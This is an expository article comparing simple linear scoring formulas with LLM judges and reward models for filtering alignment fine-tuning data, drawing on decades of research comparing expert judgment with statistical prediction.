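# Simple Linear Scoring Rules and Learned Judges for Filtering Alignment Training Data

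## What is filtered, who or what does the filtering, and how a filter is tested

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next word of an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that show an assistant how to follow instructions, what tone to take, and when to refuse. These examples are called alignment training data, and developers usually have more of them than they want to use, so they filter them. The filter can be a fixed formula that adds up a few measurable properties of each example, or a person or model that reads the example and gives an overall verdict. Psychologists have compared statistical formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s to see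 which does better.

### The examples, and why developers throw some away

In supervised fine-tuning, each example is an instruction paired with a response. The training method is the same next-word prediction as before, except that developers mask the instruction, so the model learns to produce responses rather than predict what users ask (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A wrong response teaches the model a wrong answer. The datasets have grown quickly, from 52,000 examples in Alpaca, an early public set from 2023, to about a million in later ones such as Tülu 3.

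A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a rater preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers can fine-tune a model directly on these pairs, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, or use them to build a separate scoring model, described below.

The candidate pool is the full set of examples before filtering. A selector is any procedure that scores or ranks the candidates and decides which ones to keep. The retention rate is the share of candidates kept.

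Some candidate examples contain errors. Many others are repetitive, such as polite refusals of the same request, and add training time but little else. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) gives redundancy and training cost as the main reasons to select data. Another reason is to remove unsafe content. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google and DeepMind have scored pretraining text with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and dropped what it flagged. A smaller set can also train a better model than the whole pool, as it did in 12 of 18 single-domain settings in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026).

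Discarding data can also do harm. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that filtering people's comparisons of summaries generally made the scoring model trained on them less accurate. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

### One example, four selectors

Suppose a pool contains this invented example. The instruction is "My smoke alarm chirps once a minute. How do I stop it?" The response explains, in 90 well-written words, that the chirp means the battery is low and that removing the battery will stop the noise, but it doesn't mention putting in a new one.

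An indicator formula starts from indicators, which are single measurable properties of an example. Take two: the length of the response, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under some reference language model (fluent, ordinary prose has low perplexity). To put them on one scale, the developer subtracts the pool's average from each and divides by its standard deviation. If responses in the pool average 60 words with a standard deviation of 30, this one has a standardized length of +1.0. Say its standardized perplexity is −0.8. The general formula is

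score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ,

where each z is a standardized indicator and each w a weight. A developer who believes that longer and more fluent responses are better might simply set the weights to +1 and −1, which gives 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. With a cut-off at 1.5, the example stays in. Nothing in either indicator registers that the household now has no working smoke alarm.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare examples. Here it might return 2 out of 5, with the remark that the advice is dangerous. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and includes an instruction to ignore length. The prompt does not specify how much each factor should count, so the verdict is a holistic judgment, a single grade reached without a stated formula.

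A reward model is the scoring model that developers build from preference pairs. They take a language model, fit it with an output that produces a single number, and train it so that chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. Only differences between the numbers have a meaning. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

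P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If the smoke-alarm response scores 0.4 and another response, which recommends a new battery, scores 1.5, the difference is 1.1. The model then predicts that raters would prefer the second response about 75% of the time.

The last selector is a human rater. One rater might notice the missing battery and give a 2, while another who has been woken by a chirping alarm might give a 4. Such disagreement is normal. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its raters agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons, when chance agreement would be 50%.

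Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of one label from a strong language model at under a cent. Simple indicators can cost even less. Fu and colleagues used GPT-2, a small, old model, to score 52,000 examples in 40 minutes on a single graphics processor. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Over thousands of examples, random errors tend to cancel, but a steady preference for, say, bulleted lists affects the whole filtered set.

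Formulas and verdicts differ by degree, in how much of the weighing follows a rule that someone wrote down. The developer could add the reward score to the formula as a third indicator. If the smoke-alarm response has a standardized reward score of −1.5, its total falls from 1.8 to 0.3 and the filter removes the example. The combination is still mechanical, meaning that an explicit rule turns the same inputs into the same answer every time, but one of the inputs is now a learned verdict. Developers also commonly add explicit weights to learned judging. Lambert describes rubrics, in which a language model checks a response against a list of separate criteria, each with a numerical weight. A reward model with frozen parameters is also perfectly repeatable, though nobody can read a rule off its billions of parameters.

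### Training a model to test a selector

A good selector is one whose selections train good models. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, write this down as a definition. Take a base model f₀, fine-tune it on a dataset X, and measure the result on a set of tasks T. The quality of X is then

Perf(SFT(f₀, X), T),

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and Perf for the score on the tasks. How clean or fluent the text looks does not enter. In the vocabulary of psychological testing, this performance is the criterion, the outcome that a score is supposed to predict, and the correlation between score and criterion is the score's validity.

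The definition leads to an experiment that is simple to describe but takes a lot of compute to run. The experimenter fixes the candidate pool, the budget (how much data each selector may keep) and the training recipe, then trains a separate model on the data each selector chooses and compares the models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built *DataComp-LM*, a testbed for pretraining data, because researchers had so often failed to hold these conditions constant. When two teams use different architectures, amounts of compute or training settings, nobody can tell whether the data made one model better than the other. Studies of fine-tuning have had a similar problem. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that they vary widely in how much data they keep and often leave out the untuned model as a baseline.

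Comparing selectors on "the same budget" requires care in defining the budget, because a selector that favors long responses will pick more training text for the same number of examples. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) avoided this problem by ranking examples on an indicator and dividing the ranking into thirds with about equal amounts of text.

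The most important comparison is with a random baseline, a training set of the same size drawn at random from the same pool. Many papers instead report that their selected subset beat the full pool, as in the 12-of-18 figure above. That comparison is useful, but it cannot show that the scoring caused the improvement, because a random subset might also have beaten the full pool. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) includes both comparisons and adds a third baseline that keeps the longest responses, to test whether an elaborate judge improves on selecting by length alone.

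They also trained every condition three times with different random seeds. The seed sets things like the order in which the model sees the examples, and changing it alone changes the final model. Test scores also vary when the model stays the same. Lambert reports that when the developers of the Olmo 3 models ran the same tests repeatedly on the same finished models, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval 3, which tests chat responses, and 0.22 points on the knowledge test MMLU. A one-point lead on AlpacaEval 3 could therefore be noise, even before counting the variation between training runs. Necula and colleagues used a single seed for all 48 of their main training runs and list this among their limitations. Training runs are so expensive that most teams have to choose between testing more selectors and testing each one with enough repeated runs.

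### Agreement with human grades

Because training is expensive, many researchers check a selector against human grades instead. For reward models the usual measure is accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as agreement with the true ranking of pairs of responses. The evidence is mixed on whether a selector with better agreement also picks better training data.

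Li, Fang and colleagues found that human quality judgments had only limited value in identifying good pretraining text. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by using them to train language models through reinforcement learning, where the reward score steers the model's updates. Accuracy on a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2, correlated negatively with the quality of the trained models. This result calls for some caution, because quality was measured with another reward model and reinforcement learning is not filtering. The benchmark's own paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025), reports a more positive result for a use much closer to filtering. It found that accuracy on the benchmark predicted well how a reward model would perform when picking the best of several responses. That result concerns the picked responses themselves, before any model had been trained on them.

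The gap exists because a grader looks at one example at a time, while an example's value for training depends on what the model can already do and what else is in the set. Ten thousand excellent answers to nearly the same question would all earn top marks, but the model would learn nothing about anything else from them. Grades for single examples don't measure coverage, meaning how well the selected set represents the variety of the pool. Gondara and colleagues used judges that differed a good deal in how closely they matched reference grades, but the researchers state that their design cannot show whether closer agreement gives better training data.

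### When the examiner shares the selector's tastes

Models trained on the filtered data still have to be graded, and for open-ended answers the grader is usually an LLM judge. The evaluation is circular if the same judge, or a closely related one, also selected the training data. For example, if the judge overrates cheerful openings and bold headings, it will select responses that have them, the trained model will produce them, and the judge will give them high scores. The filter will appear to have improved the model, though a different reader might see no improvement.

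Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a closely related effect. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student model on each set, and then had the three original models judge the students. When the students were built on Qwen-2.5-14B and tested on Arena-Hard, GPT-4o and Gemini each favored the student trained on its own responses, giving it win rates that were on average 37.1% higher, in relative terms, than the mean of the two judges' figures. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the same measure was only 1.0%. The effect is therefore large for some pairs of models and almost absent for others, and there is no obvious way to know in advance which pairs will show it. It is probably weaker when a judge only selects text written by others than when it writes the text itself.

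*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of strong models' preference for their own output was justified because that output was better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on tasks the judge was bad at, where a developer most needs an outside check.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers used the Perspective API classifier to filter training text, label datasets and grade the finished models. It wrongly flagged a disproportionate amount of African-American English and of writing by and about gay and transgender people. Filtering removed that text, and because the same classifier then scored the models, the test could not reveal the loss.

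To avoid grading a filter with a judge that shares its biases, researchers can use tasks with known answers, human raters, or several unrelated judges. Gondara and colleagues selected data with one DeepSeek model, then graded the trained models with four judges and analyzed each judge's results separately. One of the four was another DeepSeek model, so the other three provide stronger evidence. They also checked whether longer answers or heavier formatting could explain the gains. This check addresses known biases, but not unidentified ones that all language models may share.

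### When the data change

A selector that passed its test on one pool may fail on the next because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or check the selector and the data it is later applied to. Let x be the indicators of an example and y its value in training. In one form of shift, the mix of examples, P(x), changes, while the relation between indicators and value stays the same. In the other form, that relation, P(y | x), changes, so the same indicator values go with a different outcome.

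The first form occurs routinely with reward models. Developers test them on benchmarks with varied prompts and responses from many models, then use them in reinforcement learning on one set of prompts and the responses of the one model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark data differ substantially from the training data. This is probably part of why accuracy on RewardBench 2 was such a poor guide in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, where accuracy on the actual training prompts was a considerably better one.

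Necula and colleagues encountered the second form. One of their indicators was alignment, the similarity in content between a prompt and its response, as computed by a small language model. In a dataset called Natural Instructions, training on examples with higher alignment generally produced better models, though the gap was small. In another, FLAN, the middle third did best. They explain this by a different indicator, the length of the response relative to the prompt, which was the most dependable of the four they tried. In Natural Instructions, 48.7% of the examples with the highest length ratio were in the top third for alignment. In FLAN, only 20.0% were, and 49.2% were in the middle third. When they removed those examples from FLAN, the middle third lost its advantage. Alignment was apparently a proxy for the length ratio, but high alignment was not a reliable sign of a high ratio in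 FLAN.

A developer with a new pool can catch the first form more easily, because comparing the lengths, topics and scores of the old and new pools takes almost no effort and doesn't require training a model. Comparing alignment scores alone would not have revealed the FLAN reversal, and finding it took training runs on the new data.

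## What comparisons of experts and formulas found

Parole boards, hospitals and universities had to choose among people on the basis of a file, and researchers could later check how the choices turned out. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of experts with formulas back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. For each man he listed 21 facts, such as age, type of offense and number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were favorable. This is an indicator formula with unit weights, because every fact counts the same and experts decided in advance whether each one was favorable. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of the 68 men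 with at least 16 favorable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Prison psychiatrists had also assessed the men. One psychiatrist's predictions of parole violation were right 30% of the time. Another's were right 51% of the time, the same as Burgess's count. Recht reports that predictions of success were right 86% of the time for the count and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists, whereas Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate on these predictions. The count also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction undecided.

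Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant an expert's holistic judgment. He considered only problems with a few possible outcomes, where the expert has at least the information used in the formula. The formula matched or beat the experts in every study but one, and that one had inflated statistics, so Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. They argue that a tie should favor the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl calculated that deciding about a patient in a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

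### Collecting information and combining it

Meehl's question was how to combine information after it has been collected, though some critics thought he was defending psychological tests against interviews. Tests and interviews are both ways of collecting information, and the results of either can go into a formula or an expert's overall impression. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer used this distinction in a review, sorting studies by whether a person or a mechanical procedure had collected the data and, separately, by which of the two had combined them. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, conclude from Sawyer's review and a later one that the method of combination matters more than the method of collection, and that people are better at collecting information than at combining it.

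A 1941 study of electroshock therapy shows how separate the two steps can be. Wittman's scale predicted the outcome for schizophrenic patients by combining 30 ratings of each one. Some ratings were nearly factual, such as the duration of the illness, and others were highly speculative, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on earlier research. The psychiatric staff made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment. The scale was right for about 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, and the staff for about 52%. For the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced the later ratings of outcome, which would have made the staff look more accurate. Since so much of the scale's input was clinical opinion, its advantage did not come from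 replacing opinion with measurement.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a starker case, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived. A regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival, so the doctors had noticed useful information that was missing from their overall ratings.

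The same could be true of a language model that filters training data. Its overall grade might be poor even though its answers to narrower questions, such as whether a response contains an error or follows the instruction, are good indicators for a formula. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed patient records, so a formula can use kinds of information that no machine could read in Meehl's day.

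### Judges, random weights and regression on five tasks

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had compared several ways to combine the same information. The table gives the validity of each.

| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Linear model of the judge | Random weights | Unit weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
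| Illinois grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Illinois grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given | .97 |

A linear model of a judge uses the weights that best reproduce that judge's own verdicts. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan fixed the sign of each indicator's weight in advance, drew the sizes at random 10,000 times, and averaged the resulting validities. The last two columns show results for fitted weights. For "Same cases", the researchers tested the weights on the data used to fit them, which gives the highest correlation any linear formula could reach in that sample. "New cases" is the fairer test because it uses data that was not used to fit the weights.

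In the psychiatric study, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, to estimate whether each of 861 patients would later be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. Regression did much better than unit weights (.46 against .34), and unit weights did only a little better than the average psychologist. Dawes estimates that fitted weights overtake unit weights at 15 or 20 cases per indicator, and this sample had about 78 patients per score, so regression would be expected to do better. Unit weights are a poor choice for a developer who has this much outcome data.

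The Illinois grades belonged to 90 first-year graduate students in psychology. The ten indicators included aptitude tests, college grades and ratings by peers. Eighty other Illinois students and 41 Oregon students predicted the grades. Both groups judged the same students from the same indicators, so the results for random weights, unit weights and regression are identical in both rows. The second row adds evidence only about judges. With nine students per indicator, regression reached .69 on the cases used to fit it but .57 on new ones, slightly below unit weights at .60.

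The formula for the Oregon faculty ratings used three indicators, which were the student's Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of their college. The unit-weighted sum of these correlated .48 with later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students, while the admissions committee's own ratings correlated only .19. But Dawes could calculate the committee's figure for just 23 of the students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. By the standard calculation, a correlation of .19 among 23 people has a 95% confidence interval of about −.24 to .56, which includes the .48 of unit weights. The committee had also admitted all of the students, and a correlation usually shrinks when low-rated cases are missing. This row is therefore weak evidence that the committee was worse than the formula.

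In a laboratory experiment, Yntema and Torgerson asked participants to judge the values of ellipses and told them the right answer after every trial. They calculated each true value by multiplying the ellipse's size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and adding the products. Adding the three properties with equal weights still gave a correlation of .97 with the true values, while the participants' judgments averaged .84 despite the feedback.

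Unit weights beat the average judge on every task, by .06 to .29. Dawes's explanation is that formulas with different weights produce very similar rankings as long as the weights have the right signs.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

The second column of results comes from a procedure psychologists call bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. The researcher collects a judge's verdicts on a set of cases, runs a regression to find the weights on the indicators that best reproduce those verdicts, and then uses the formula in place of the judge. The formula is fitted only to the judge's verdicts and uses no outcome data, yet it tends to predict outcomes better than the judge does.

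Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with the psychiatric data, where 26 of the 29 psychologists did worse than the models of their own judgments. In the Illinois study, every judge did worse than their own model. The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. Kuncel and colleagues note that a judge may give past accomplishments a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next. The regression keeps the judge's average weights and drops these variations, most of which are errors.

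Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which had gone bankrupt within three years, and asked them to pick out the failures. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions. When he rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. A few extreme values can also distort an indicator formula, so response length is likely to need rescaling in a pool with a handful of very long answers.

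In Libby's data, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly. Only nine of the 43 officers did better.

Goldberg and others thought that bootstrapping worked because it distilled the judge's expertise. The random weights cast doubt on this, because on average they did about as well as the models of the judges, and for the Oregon ratings they did much better (.39 against .25). The judges had apparently contributed little beyond knowing whether each indicator should count for or against.

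A developer can also fit a linear model to an LLM judge's grades, but the gain may be smaller. If model labels are consistent but biased, as Lambert suggests as a rule of thumb, the formula has less inconsistency to remove and will tend to reproduce the bias.

### How often the experts won

William Grove and colleagues made the broadest count of these comparisons, published in full in 2000 and summarized earlier by Grove and Meehl. They searched the English-language literature since the 1920s for studies that predicted health outcomes or human behavior by both expert judgment and formula, and found 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The subjects ranged from medical diagnosis to parole violations and business failures. Grove and colleagues left out studies in which the experts and the formula had predicted different cases, because one side might have had easier cases. In most of the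 remaining studies, the experts had all of the formula's information plus some of their own, and the formula never had more information than the experts.

A study counted as a win if the difference in accuracy was at least 0.1 on a standardized scale, roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time, or between correlations of .50 and .57. The formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 were ties. Recht reports 46% for the formula, 48% ties and just under 6% for the experts, which differs from these counts by about one study.

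Grove had hoped that the experts' eight wins would reveal an area in which judgment excels, but they had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed the wins to chance and to the experts' extra information. Nobody has shown that this explains each of the eight, but if the two methods were equally good, the wins should have split about evenly, not 64 to 8. Experience and years of training made almost no difference to how the experts performed against the formula. Weighted linear formulas did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well, which fits Dawes's warning that adding indicators without first standardizing them makes no sense.

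A smaller meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006 reached a similar result. Recht reports that statistical methods did better on 52% of its 48 predictions, experts did better on 10%, and the two were comparable on 38%.

Hiring and university admission resemble data filtering more closely than diagnosis does, because they also involve picking the best part of a pool. Kuncel and colleagues collected 25 samples from 17 studies of such decisions. They give two main estimates of how well formulas predict, because weights fitted to one sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. The "population" estimate corrects for this, assuming that the user keeps refining the weights as data come in. The stricter "new sample" estimate is for weights fitted once and then applied to other people.

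| Outcome | Samples | Formula (population) | Formula (new sample) | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Promotion | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Job training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| University grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

For job performance, the improvement from .28 to .44 is more than 50%. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants and combines the information holistically loses about a quarter of the selection system's potential benefit. For promotion and for academic outcomes other than grades, the formula's advantage disappears on the stricter estimate.

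The formula used equal weights in five of the nine job-performance samples and outperformed the experts in all five, by between .07 and .12. The largest gap among the nine, .78 against .35 before any correction, came from a regression fitted to only 35 people. For equal weights, a gain of about .1 is therefore more realistic than the average gap of .16.

The last row of the table rests on little data. One of its three samples is Dawes's Oregon study of 23 students. In another, with 38 graduate students, the faculty's ratings beat the formula by .74 to .54, though the faculty had one more measure of achievement than the formula did.

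### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting experts override a formula. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, so a formula gives a 90% probability that he will go this Friday. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg will correctly put the probability close to zero. The broken leg is decisive, but so rare that nobody thought to include it in the formula. The smoke-alarm response that didn't account for the new battery is a similar case.

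Whether overriding a formula helps depends on which cases the expert picks. Say a formula gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert reverses 100 of them. If the formula is as accurate on those 100 as on the rest, the expert makes 70 correct predictions wrong and corrects 30 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 70% to 66%. Overriding improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert reverses. Most hunches don't meet this requirement, though cases like the broken leg easily do.

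There is substantial but indirect evidence that experts find too few such cases. In most of Grove's studies, experts had information that the formula lacked, which gave them a chance to notice broken legs, yet they beat the formula in only eight studies overall. A second test takes the expert's verdicts and the outcomes, removes from each whatever a linear formula can account for, and correlates the remainders. If experts regularly saw something that the formula missed, the remainders would correlate. According to Kuncel and colleagues, a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth found that this correlation is typically zero or very small. However, one broken leg would barely change a correlation over hundreds of cases. These results are therefore much stronger evidence against experts who adjust many predictions than against an expert who overrides the formula twice a year.

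A natural compromise is to start with the formula's result and allow limited changes, with a written reason for each. Kuncel and colleagues recommend this as an idea that needs research. They cite a 1987 survey of psychologists who assess individual job candidates, in which 2% used purely mechanical methods and nearly half mixed formula and judgment in some way, but it is unknown how well the mixtures worked. Dawes adds that exceptions can be unfair, because admitting one low-scoring applicant for a special talent means rejecting someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. The same problem arises with any fixed budget. A reviewer who keeps a favorite training example despite its low score pushes out another that nobody reread.

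Recht thinks the comparison favors formulas by construction, because Meehl scored both sides on their average success. If 60% of people with identical information in their files succeed, the most accurate prediction for that group is "will succeed", and an expert who sees only the files has no basis for treating its members differently. A rule that looks up past rates gives the best answer for every such group, provided the future resembles the past. This explains the success of formulas fitted to plenty of data well, but it is a weaker explanation for Burgess's count or Dawes's random weights, because nobody had derived those weights from past rates.

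Filtering meets some of Meehl's conditions, since the developer either keeps or drops each example and cares about the overall result. But a single training example, unlike a parolee who either returns to crime or doesn't, has no outcome of its own that is easy to observe. The developer therefore cannot count how often examples with a given score "succeed".

### Objections and replies

Robert Holt, a psychologist who defended clinical judgment, criticized details of several studies in 1970. He also suggested that clinicians aim more at understanding people than at predicting what they will do. Dawes replied that understanding should bring at least some ability to predict, and that he could find no study in which experts had predicted better than a formula when both used the same codable information. Grove's eight exceptions do not clearly refute Dawes, because experts in these studies often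 had extra information.

In 1978, Remus and Jenicke objected to the use of correlations because some mistakes are more serious than others. Calling a psychotic patient neurotic, they argued, may do more harm than the reverse. Dawes answered that most social choices are comparative. A university with k places wants the best k applicants, and a correlation reflects how well a method ranks them. He also noted that his critics had not shown any way of weighting the mistakes that would have made the judges more accurate than the formulas. His point about ranking applies to a developer who wants the best 5,000 of 50,000 examples, but it is less convincing for safety data. One response with instructions for a weapon may do more harm than a hundred dull ones, and a correlation over the whole pool gives no extra weight to the mistake of keeping it.

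Others suspected that averaging hides the outstanding judges. In Goldberg's study, 5 of the 29 psychologists did better than unit weights and none did better than regression. In the Illinois study, no judge did better than unit weights. Some critics said the researchers had chosen the wrong experts, or the wrong outcomes, since first-year grades and diagnoses are short-term and not very profound. Dawes conceded that long-term outcomes could give different results. He saw no reason why they should, because the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and his opponents had had 25 years to produce a counterexample.

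In graduate admissions, the formula correlated about .4 with later ratings and the committee about .2. A dean objected that "Twice nothing is nothing." The formula accounted for 16% of the variance in students' ratings and the committee for 4%. Dawes found it remarkable that anyone could predict even 16%, given how much chance affects a career. The dean had assumed that some better method could predict the other 84%, but Dawes saw no grounds for that.

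The most important objection for training data is that a formula developed in one setting may not work in another. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula that beats clinicians by 20 points elsewhere can lose 10 points in a new setting and still beat them. Clinicians also carry habits from one setting to the next, and nobody checks those either. Kuncel and colleagues argue that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power unless an indicator's weight changes from positive to negative, which they say no one has observed in research on hiring.

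Something similar happened with Necula and colleagues' alignment scores in FLAN, where a positive weight would have favored the wrong examples. Dawes had written in 1979 that linear models work well when a higher value on each indicator goes with a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. For doubts about a new setting, Grove and Meehl recommend tallying the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases, a job they would give to a trainee or a clerk, but the same check on a new candidate pool requires training runs.

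## Why equal weights predict nearly as well as fitted ones

In Dawes's studies of students, weights not fitted to any outcome predicted new cases better than regression weights did. Arithmetic explains most of this result and also shows when equal weights will fail.

### The validity of a sum

Suppose a developer has M indicators, standardizes each one, and sets its sign so that higher values should go with better outcomes. Write v₁, v₂ and so on for their validities, and r for the average correlation between pairs of indicators. If the criterion is standardized too, its covariance with the sum of the indicators is simply the sum of the validities. The variance of the sum consists of M variances, each equal to 1, plus M(M − 1) correlations that average r, because each pair counts twice. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives a formula that Dawes derives in a footnote:

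validity of the sum = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r).

If four standardized indicators each have a validity of .3 and correlate .2 with one another, their validities add up to 1.2 and their sum has a standard deviation of √6.4, or 2.53. The validity of the sum is therefore 1.2/2.53, or .47. The sum predicts better than any single indicator because the indicators' errors partly cancel.

When indicators are correlated, they share errors, so less of the error cancels when they are added. The sum of the four would reach .60 if they were uncorrelated, but only .38 if they correlated at .5. A fifth indicator that measures something new therefore adds more than another variation on response length.

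The footnote also explains why unit weights beat the average set of random weights in Dawes's table. Averaging thousands of random formulas with the right signs gives the unit-weighted formula, and an average of several predictions correlates better with the outcome than the individual predictions do on average.

### The flat maximum

The formula X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y does the reverse. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the covariance between the formulas is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 5, so they correlate 4/5, or .80. The equal-weight formula X + Y correlates .95 with both. If X and Y correlate .5, even the first two formulas correlate .93 with each other.

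Psychologists call this the flat maximum: validity stays close to its highest value across a wide range of weights. For instance, if the four validities are .4, .3, .3 and .2 instead of .3 each, the best formula gives the first indicator five times the weight of the last. Its validity is .50, compared with .47 for unit weights.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to estimate this loss in general. He assumed k uncorrelated, standardized indicators whose true regression weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between .25 and .75, and replaced every weight with .5. Replacing a true weight β with .5 reduces the explained share of the criterion's variance by (β − .5)². The average of that square is 1/48, so the expected loss across k indicators is k/48. Wainer published half that, k/96, because he integrated the square over the interval without dividing by the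 interval's width of .5.

Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, credits J. E. Laughlin with correcting the theorem in 1978, in an exchange to which Wainer contributed a second article. Rozeboom also found a more serious problem. Wainer's assumptions cannot hold for more than three indicators, because uncorrelated indicators explain a share of the variance equal to the sum of their squared weights. Weights spread around .5 have squares that average more than .25, so four of them would explain more than 100% of the variance. With three, the best weights explain 81% on average and equal weights about 75%. That loss is small, but criteria this predictable are rare, and in Dawes's table only the artificial ellipses come close.

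Rozeboom's own result is more useful. Let c be the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean, a measure of how unequal they are. Let α = Mr / (1 + (M − 1)r), which is a standard measure of how consistently a set of indicators measures one thing. Of the variance that the best weights can explain, equal weights typically keep a share of about

1 / (1 + c²(1 − α)).

For the formula with validities of .4, .3, .3 and .2, c² is .22 and α is .5, so the share is 90%, which matches the drop from .50 to .47. Ten indicators that correlate .5 have an α of .91. Even if the standard deviation of their best weights equals the mean, equal weights keep about 92%. The choice of weights matters least when a developer has many indicators of roughly the same thing, and more when there are only a few unrelated ones.

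### What it costs to fit the weights

So far we have assumed that the best weights are known exactly. In practice, regression estimates them from a sample, so the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. In the example with four equal validities, the best weight on each standardized indicator is .19. With 40 cases, the standard error of each fitted weight is about .16, so any given weight has about an 11% chance of coming out negative. With 80 cases, the standard error falls to .11 and the chance to 4%.

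This is the reason for Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per indicator. He based it on computer simulations by three other researchers and on mathematical work, including a 1975 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. The exact number depends on how predictable the criterion is and how the indicators correlate, so the rule is only a rough guide.

Einhorn and Hogarth found, in Wainer's summary, that equal weights often predict new cases better than regression and almost never do drastically worse. The sample can't distort equal weights, because they aren't estimated from it. Einhorn and Hogarth did not recommend equal weights for samples large enough to show that the true weights differ. Wainer disagreed, arguing that even perfectly known weights would improve predictions only a little. The psychiatric data in Dawes's table favor Einhorn and Hogarth, since regression predicted clearly better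 than equal weights with 861 patients.

For a filter, the supply of cases is the main constraint. A psychologist gets one case from each student, but a developer needs a training run for each case. Fitting weights for four indicators would take 60 to 80 runs under Dawes's rule, more than the 48 main runs in Necula and colleagues' study. Unit weights need no runs if the developer already knows the sign of each indicator.

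### From validity to a filtered set

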